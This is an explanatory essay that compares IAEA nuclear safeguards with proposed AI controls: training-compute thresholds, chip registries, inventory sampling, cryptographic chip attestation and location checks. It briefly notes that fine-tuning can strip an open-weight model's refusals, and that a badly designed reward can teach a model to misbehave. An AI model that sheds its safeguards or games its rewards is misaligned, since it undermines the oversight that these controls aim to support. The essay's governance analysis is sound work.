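# Technical controls on open-weight AI models and large training runs, compared with nuclear safeguards

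## What nuclear safeguards do and what AI controls would have to do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, which consist of accounting, inspection and surveillance, to check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Companies, researchers and officials who worry about dangerous artificial intelligence have proposed similar controls. Some would let an outside body see who is training very large AI models, and on what machines. Others would limit what people can do with models that anyone can download. No international inspectorate for AI exists, so the comparison is mostly between a system with nearly seventy years of practice and a collection of designs, prototypes and a few national laws.

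### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power and weapons programmes use the same materials and much of the same equipment. Uranium and plutonium fuel reactors, and certain forms of both can be used in bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons why inspectors concentrate on these elements. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, much harder than designing one. Both elements are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

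The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 member states, is a bargain over this shared technology. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets out its terms. The five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help anyone else acquire them. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of its civil nuclear industry. In exchange, it keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a claim to share in other members' equipment, materials and know-how. All members, including the five, undertake to negotiate towards disarmament.

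The treaty also binds suppliers, who may sell nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material. Governments and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group police those sales, and the IAEA has no part in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts the same division for AI, where any limit on chip exports would depend on states acting together outside the inspecting body.

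The IAEA dates from 1957 and is not a party to the NPT, but the treaty gives it the job of inspecting. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control anywhere. The five weapon states have no such duty. They have volunteered some or all of their civil facilities, and the agency picks which of these to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. The states with the largest arsenals therefore face the lightest inspection, and two of them, the United States and China, are the states an AI agreement would most need to bind.

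### Correctness and completeness

Safeguards begin with a state declaring what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA must then check whether the declaration is correct (what the state declared is true) and complete (it declared everything it had to). The IAEA (2013), in a report to its governing board, described both checks as a right and an obligation. Together they should give credible assurance that nobody has diverted material from declared activities and that no undeclared activities exist.

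Inspectors can detect a shortfall in a declared store by recounting it, but a secret plant appears in no record, so they have to search for it. IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities until 1991, when a clandestine Iraqi weapons programme came to light, part of it hidden inside the programme that Iraq had declared. The IAEA acknowledges in a brochure that safeguards had worked well on declared material but that the agency was poorly equipped to find anything else. In 1995, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA's board reaffirmed that comprehensive safeguards agreements should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct.

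Some remedies, such as satellite imagery and sampling dust for nuclear traces, needed no new law. For those that did, the board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that adopts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. It must also report research that involves no nuclear material, and give inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. States can decline to sign, but 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force by 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

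Baker reviewed the track record and found that comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though in every case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a bomb. Comprehensive agreements with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. That is encouraging evidence for the protocol, but it rests on at most a handful of known attempts at serious cheating, and it leaves out any programme that was never discovered.

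### How the IAEA judges a state

About once a year, the agency draws a formal conclusion about each state. It bases this conclusion on the state's own reports, the agency's inspections and measurements, and other sources, including scientific papers, trade publications, satellite pictures and tips from other governments.

Suppose a state reports a stock of enriched uranium at a fuel plant. Inspectors weigh and sample the stock, check their seals and camera footage, and compare the plant's books with the state's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Meanwhile, an analyst notices a new building in commercial satellite images, or a paper by local scientists on a process the state never mentioned. Neither proves a violation, so the IAEA asks for an explanation and, if the state has an Additional Protocol, can ask to enter the building and swab its surfaces for dust, since a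 few particles of processed uranium or plutonium can reveal undeclared work. Any one of these sources can mislead, but a state that wants to cheat has to keep all of them consistent with one another for years.

State reports make up most of the information the agency holds, and according to its brochure, third parties supply a very small part. But Baker gives tips from national intelligence agencies a leading role in finding undeclared sites. Both accounts can be right, because one good tip may do more to reveal a hidden plant than many routine reports.

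The agency also decides where to inspect most closely. A group of its specialists lists the routes by which a given state could get weapon-usable material, whether by diverting declared stock, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimates how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. The agency checks short routes, and those through the most sensitive materials and processes, more often and more intensively.

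The IAEA's conclusion about a state depends on how much the state has let the agency see. For 2024 the agency reported on 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. For another 61 it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. It reached the same narrower conclusion for a further 31 states that had no protocol. So 27 years after its board approved the protocol, the agency draws the broader conclusion for fewer than half of the states under safeguards.

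A finding of correctness is not permanent either. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, notes that for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. Iran had not let the agency verify previously declared highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's safeguards operation is small for what it covers. In 2023 it had a regular budget of €162 million, €28 million in extra contributions, and 848 staff, about 275 of them inspectors, for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

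### How developers make a large model, and how it reaches users

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A developer starts with random weights and feeds the model text, code or images. The model predicts what comes next, and software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. This process, repeated over trillions of words, is called a training run. The developer usually then trains the model further, at much lower cost, to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones.

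Training an AI model takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total for a model is its training compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, which is ten million billion billion operations. No ordinary computer could finish that in a lifetime, so developers run thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in one or more data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal network to make them work as one machine. The trained model is a file that fits on a hard drive.

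A company can share a model's abilities in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and answer users' requests, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The company can then log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its own. Users of an open-weight model can study it, adapt it and run it on private data without sending that data to anyone. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and can use this to stop it from refusing requests. The developer does not see what users do with the model and cannot recall the copies.

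Anyone who wants to limit dangerous AI therefore has two control problems: watching the making of models, and limiting models that already exist.

Nuclear practice helps most with monitoring model development, because large training runs need large amounts of specialised hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. It treats limits on compute as a proxy for model safety, which an agreement would ideally govern directly but which the field does not yet understand well enough to write into a rule. Wasil and colleagues reduce the task to detecting two violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. An inspector could ask the IAEA's two questions almost unchanged, namely whether a declared data centre is doing what its owner declared and whether there are undeclared data centres.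 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts its framework from the same division.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for limits on models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, inspecting data centres cannot stop people from obtaining them. Controls therefore have to act before publication, either by building in safeguards that survive fine-tuning or by stopping the developer from publishing the weights. Nuclear inspectors have never faced quite this problem, because passing on plutonium does not create another copy of it.

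### From Acheson and Lilienthal to OpenAI

Proposals to put a dangerous technology under an international authority are older than the IAEA. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, published a plan drawn up largely by consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police a world in which each nation ran its own uranium mines and plutonium plants. They wanted an international authority to own and operate the dangerous parts of the industry and leave only the safer parts to nations. Any national plant of the forbidden kind would then be a warning, so inspectors would not have to guess its owner's intentions. Bernard Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto and presented the revised plan to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union rejected it, and it was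 never adopted.

President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to a more modest arrangement, an agency that inspects national industries but does not own them. The 1946 plan is still read in AI governance. Wasil and colleagues cite it for the standard they set for their own methods, early and reliable warning. They count a warning as early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and as reliable if detection is very likely.

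The AI version of the idea became prominent with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post of 22 May 2023 by three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In the central passage, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the three expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The passage treats either threshold as sufficient, but capability is much harder to inspect than compute, because an outsider can count chips and has no comparable way to measure what a model can do.

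*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls IAEA safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but objects that inspectors assessing AI capabilities would have nothing comparable to centrifuges to count.

### Twenty-four safeguards tools and their AI counterparts

Most of this argument has been about whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI", who would sit on its board, and whether the great powers would obey it. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and sorts them into the three streams of information. For each tool, Krawec looks for one counterpart in model development and another in compute.

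Krawec then assesses four kinds of feasibility for the counterparts. Technical feasibility depends on how complex a tool would be to build, and institutional feasibility on whether one party could set it up alone or many would have to cooperate. Political feasibility depends on who would want the tool and be able to put it in place, and temporal feasibility on whether it could exist within a year or would take many years, perhaps decades. Krawec examines three of the tools at length and gives each an overall rating based on judgement rather than a trial.

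The high rating goes to a database of public information. The IAEA's version, the Open Source Information System, searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle, takes in new material twice a day, and tags each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI counterpart could gather model releases, research papers, patents, company announcements and shipping records for chips. The rating is high mainly because an independent research group could build the AI database without permission from any government or company.

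Voluntary reporting rates medium. Since 1993 states have been able to report certain materials and trade to the IAEA beyond what their agreements require. Krawec sees an early counterpart in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, and would add incident reports, known cases of misuse and participation in outside audits. Companies already have some motive to publish, if only to head off stricter laws, but they can stop whenever they like. The parallel is also weak because the nuclear scheme supplements declarations that states must make and inspectors check, while the AI scheme would have no mandatory declarations to supplement.

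Hardware inventories rate low. Nuclear facilities must send the IAEA an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of all their nuclear material, which the agency checks against its own measurements. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of everything in a data centre, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment. Krawec finds the idea sound in concept, but the obstacle is that no central body has the power to demand such a list.

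The ratings closely follow how much consent each tool needs, with the tool that needs the least rated highest. The order of importance is roughly reversed in the nuclear system, which relies mostly on mandatory declarations and the inspections that test them. The IAEA uses public information mainly to corroborate them. A public database would be worth having and might well reveal a large data centre that nobody had announced, but it could not by itself show what the chips inside were doing. Krawec does not propose to rely on it alone, and recommends that AI verification copy the IAEA's habit of checking separate streams of information against each other. These would be public sources, third-party inspection or monitoring, and disclosures that, for now, remain voluntary.

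## How much training compute should trigger controls

Inspectors need a threshold for concern. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For AI, legislators and treaty drafters have mostly based the threshold on training compute. The nuclear thresholds have remained useful for decades, but the best-known AI threshold ran into problems within about three years.

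### What the significant quantity rests on

Both metals explode through a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps the reaction going. A bomb designer can lower it by compressing the metal or by surrounding it with something that reflects neutrons back. But the properties of the nuclei, such as how readily they split, limit how far any design can lower it.

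The IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, because a significant quantity also allows for the metal a bomb-maker would lose in processing. It is a planning figure, and a smaller amount can be enough for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

Time matters as much as quantity. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built the workshops, tested the processes and made every other component. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

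The time inspectors take to detect a diversion should roughly match these conversion times, according to agency guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency may accept a longer delay in a state where it has concluded that nothing undeclared exists. Its standard detection goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

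Inspectors also have to consider what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which a state takes a little material at a time until the total reaches a significant quantity. To detect this, the agency checks the balance over a whole accounting period. An AI rule would need something similar, since a developer could train a model in several stages and keep each stage below the threshold.

### Counting the operations in a training run

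A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters, or weights, and D the number of training tokens, which are words and word fragments. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N includes only the weights used.

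Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure.

A developer could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100's peak speed is close to 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A well-run cluster gets about 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. At that speed, the run takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 289,000 chip-days.

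Newer chips reduce these numbers. Most new spending on AI chips now goes to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, the same run takes about 116,000 chip-days, or 1,300 chips for 90 days. Training in less precise 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve that.

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because the developer would do better to start later with faster chips and better methods. Even a nine-month run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,100 H100s.

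The same run can also be very short. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If its owner could devote all of it to one run at the same efficiency, the run would take under five hours, and one ten times larger would take about two days. Short runs were already possible in December 2025, when Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that the largest site of that time could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

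So an AI inspector who tried to match detection time to "conversion time", as the IAEA does, might have only hours, while a nuclear inspector has weeks or months. Periodic visits would be too slow for sites of that size, so the inspector would need instruments that measure continuously.

### Where lawmakers and treaty drafters drew the line

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but may try to rebut the presumption.

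President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, use the same 10^26 threshold.

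*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes much lower thresholds. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24.

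| Instrument | Training compute (FLOP) | What it triggers | H100s needed to reach the line in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 3 |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition | 320 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports | 3,200 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | 32,000 |
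| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Mandatory safety duties | 32,000 |

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower than the American reporting threshold, because the two have different aims. The American rules are meant to identify the few most advanced models, while Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of a danger point that they admit nobody can locate. Their lower threshold also allows for progress between drafting and signature, since by then a developer could train a more capable model with the same compute. None of these thresholds is based on a measurement of how much compute a dangerous model needs.

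### What developers used in 2026

Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. Companies seldom publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. When a company discloses parameters and tokens, or chips and training time, Epoch AI calculates compute from those. Otherwise, for many language models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

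The largest known training run, according to a summary that Epoch AI had online in September 2026, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released the model more than a year earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions.

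The clearest evidence so far came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also reports that another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

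"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. After the disclosure, Nesov halved his earlier guess that the company's Opus 4 models took the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to train. Still, on Anthropic's account, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the compute threshold that California and New York set to identify frontier models.

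### Why a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 in the low case, 528 in the high case). If that projection holds, a regulator who chose this threshold to examine a few exceptional models would have hundreds to examine by 2030, many of them ordinary by then.

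Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post of December 2025, gives a far higher rate for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that somebody has already reached. The compute needed to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 in about two years at the threefold rate, and in less than seven months at the sixtyfold rate. That range is too wide to plan a schedule for revising the threshold.

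Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes training compute harder to count. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate a trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. By the formula, the small model's training run takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^23, or seventeen times as much, and Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 to train the 405B model. A rule that counts only the final run therefore leaves out nearly all the computation behind the small model. Before GPT-5 came out, *What's going on with AI progress and trends? (2025)* reported an expectation that it might be a distilled version of GPT-4.5, in which case some of its ability would come from a much larger run.

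Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Training the same Llama model on another billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifteen-thousandth of the original run. Eight H100s could do it in about nine days, and it would fall below even the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which MIRI's monitoring begins. A threshold can cover the original model, but someone who starts from its published weights does not have to repeat the original training run.

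Models can also gain ability after training, when users let them compute for longer before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 were almost equal after the first stage of training, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. A threshold can include the further training that produced part of this gain, but not the extra computation during use that produced the rest. That extra computation is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

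Nuclear engineers have become more efficient too, but at making the material. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older diffusion plants needed, so a safeguards rule written in kilowatt-hours would also have become outdated. The IAEA counts kilograms of the finished material instead. Better bomb design can somewhat reduce the amount a weapon needs, but the nuclear constants have not changed, and eighty years of weapons research since 1945 have not reduced the 6 kg requirement by a factor of a thousand.

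Training compute is more like the electricity used to enrich uranium than the enriched uranium itself. It measures the effort that went into a model, and nobody has found an amount of compute below which a model can't have dangerous abilities.

### Moving the line, or measuring something else

The obvious remedy is to revise the thresholds. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act provides for updates, but Ansari points out that it contains no automatic formula for them, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 with periodic reviews. Anthropic, by contrast, has called since June 2026 for the American threshold to be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25.

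The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to single out the largest projects has to rise as the frontier grows, while one meant to stop a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, and soon becomes intrusive. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 3,200 H100s for 90 days to train in 2026 would take about 40 H100s for the same period in 2030, within reach of a university department. Scher and colleagues accept this logic and would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much more drastic than policing large data centres.

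Another option is to measure the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit.

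A limit on pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns later. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scores 137 on the capability index to o3's 149, so such a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. A cap on pretraining might also push developers into heavier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

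According to 机器之心, Kaplan prefers an alternative in which companies keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. This comes closer to measuring the hazard, but outsiders can check compute more easily than capability. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that proving a developer stayed under a compute limit does not show that the limit was set at the right level.

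A threshold is most defensible as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger only a closer look, and tests would then decide what follows. The EU's rebuttable presumption already works somewhat like this. False alarms are acceptable if the first look takes little effort, but the threshold must be low enough to catch the models that matter, and by Anthropic's account 10^26 is now too high. A threshold of around 10^25 with light duties seems more sensible for now, though it would need frequent review.

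The commenter backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since improved threefold, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would require 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, which is hard to hide.

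Nesov's inputs are guesses, but the point about hardware does not depend entirely on them. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning even when no single run is very large. A limit on individual runs misses most of that work. Counting the chips a developer controls would capture most of it, but would not reveal how they were used.

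## Counting and locating AI chips

AI chips are easier to count than plutonium in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while a plutonium plant holds much of its stock as liquid and powder. But chips travel in ordinary boxes and emit no radiation, and the record of American export controls shows how easily a manufacturer can lose track of them.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

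The IAEA's bookkeeping system, called material accountancy, divides a state's nuclear industry into material balance areas. Each area is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records every movement, and the state reports it to the IAEA.

About once a year, the operator measures everything in the area and draws up a physical inventory listing, which itemises each batch of material and its weight. Inspectors check the listing and compare it with the books:

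material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium. It receives another 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships out 7,950 kg, and finds 238 kg on the premises at the end of the year. The formula gives 200 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 238 = 12 kg unaccounted for, or one and a half significant quantities. This can happen without anyone taking plutonium, because some sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

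At a plant of this size, measurement error can hide far more than 12 kg. The IAEA expects the error at a reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of throughput. For a throughput of 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is diverted, they have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if the missing amount is at least about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, enough for some 33 bombs.

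Nuclear material accounts can have large discrepancies. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Nobody has produced evidence of a diversion, but the accounts alone could not rule one out. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and instruments inside the process lines.

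Accounting is much simpler at an ordinary power reactor. Fuel arrives in assemblies, which are individually numbered bundles of sealed rods. Inspectors count the assemblies and check their numbers. Counting whole objects involves no measurement error, so even one missing assembly is a definite discrepancy.

### What an exact count of chips requires

For accounting purposes, AI chips resemble fuel assemblies. The same material balance formula applies to a data centre, and it should give exactly zero for an honest operator with good records.

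The share of chips that a register loses track of needs to be close to zero because, as with nuclear material, a small percentage of a large stock matters. A worldwide register of five million H100s that lost track of 1 per cent would be missing 50,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

The hardware inventory that Krawec rated low for feasibility is the counterpart of the physical inventory listing. It would have to give the serial number, model, owner and position of every chip on a site. If a central body could demand such a list, inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. The operator must hand over the list before learning which chips the inspector will pick. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has sold 1,000 and replaced them with dummies. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance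 of finding at least one dummy, because the chance of missing every dummy is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If the operator has sold only 100, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of finding one.

Reading the serial numbers is awkward because the chips sit under heat sinks inside heavy servers, often eight to a server, and the label on the outside identifies only the case. An electronic check is faster and harder to fool. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 each contain a secret cryptographic key, set at the factory, that the chip can use to sign messages. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip returns it signed, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, a test that a dummy with a copied label would fail. Software can run this check on every chip in the building, so inspectors need sampling only to test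 the software's results.

### A registry from factory to scrapyard

Inspectors also need a separate record to check an operator's inventory against, because inspecting the listed chips would not reveal that the operator had left 10,000 others off the list. A chip registry would address this by recording every chip from manufacture to destruction.

Registration is easiest at the factory because few companies make advanced AI chips. The manufacturer would register each chip's serial number and public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. Server makers, distributors and cloud companies would then report each chip they received or passed on. Every sale would produce two reports, one from the seller and one from the buyer, and a sale without a matching receipt would need an explanation. The IAEA matches reports of nuclear shipments between states in much the same way.

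The registry also has to cover the end of a chip's life. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips. Not all of those faults were permanent, but large operators replace chips routinely, and a dishonest operator could report a working chip as dead and sell it. Operators would therefore have to prove each write-off, for example by returning the chip to its manufacturer or destroying it in front of a witness.

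No international registry of this kind exists. The United States restricts which advanced chips companies may sell to China, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check who has a chip after the sale or detect its diversion through a third country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware as a promising point of control because people cannot simply copy it as they can data and algorithms. Hardware is much less useful for this purpose, however, if nobody knows where it is.

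### Chips sold before any registry

A new chip registry would have to account for millions of chips already in use. The IAEA faces a similar problem whenever a state with an established nuclear industry accepts safeguards. After South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, inspectors spent about two years studying old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced. During that work, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining.

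An AI inspectorate could reconstruct the stock of chips from manufacturers' sales ledgers, server makers' delivery notes, cloud companies' asset lists and warranty claims. Owners would register what they had, perhaps under an amnesty for chips they had acquired illegally. Chips neither registered nor documented as scrapped would be the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards. If manufacturers had sold five million chips of some type, and owners registered 4.6 million and documented scrapping 200,000, another 200,000 would be missing. Some would be broken chips in storerooms, and others might be running in a secret data centre. The calculation would not show how many were in each group, but it would put an upper limit on the size of any secret stock.

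Unregistered chips also matter less as they age, so a secret stock would remain a concern for years but not for generations. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, while a data-centre chip may be uneconomic after five or six. Better algorithms partly offset this decline. At the threefold yearly rate, one old H100 can do the work that took nine H100s two years earlier.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

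Location verification tests whether a chip is where it is recorded in a registry, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

The verifier sets up a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends a random number to the chip and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark then stops the timer and checks the signature. The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature shows that the reply came from that chip.

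The elapsed time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

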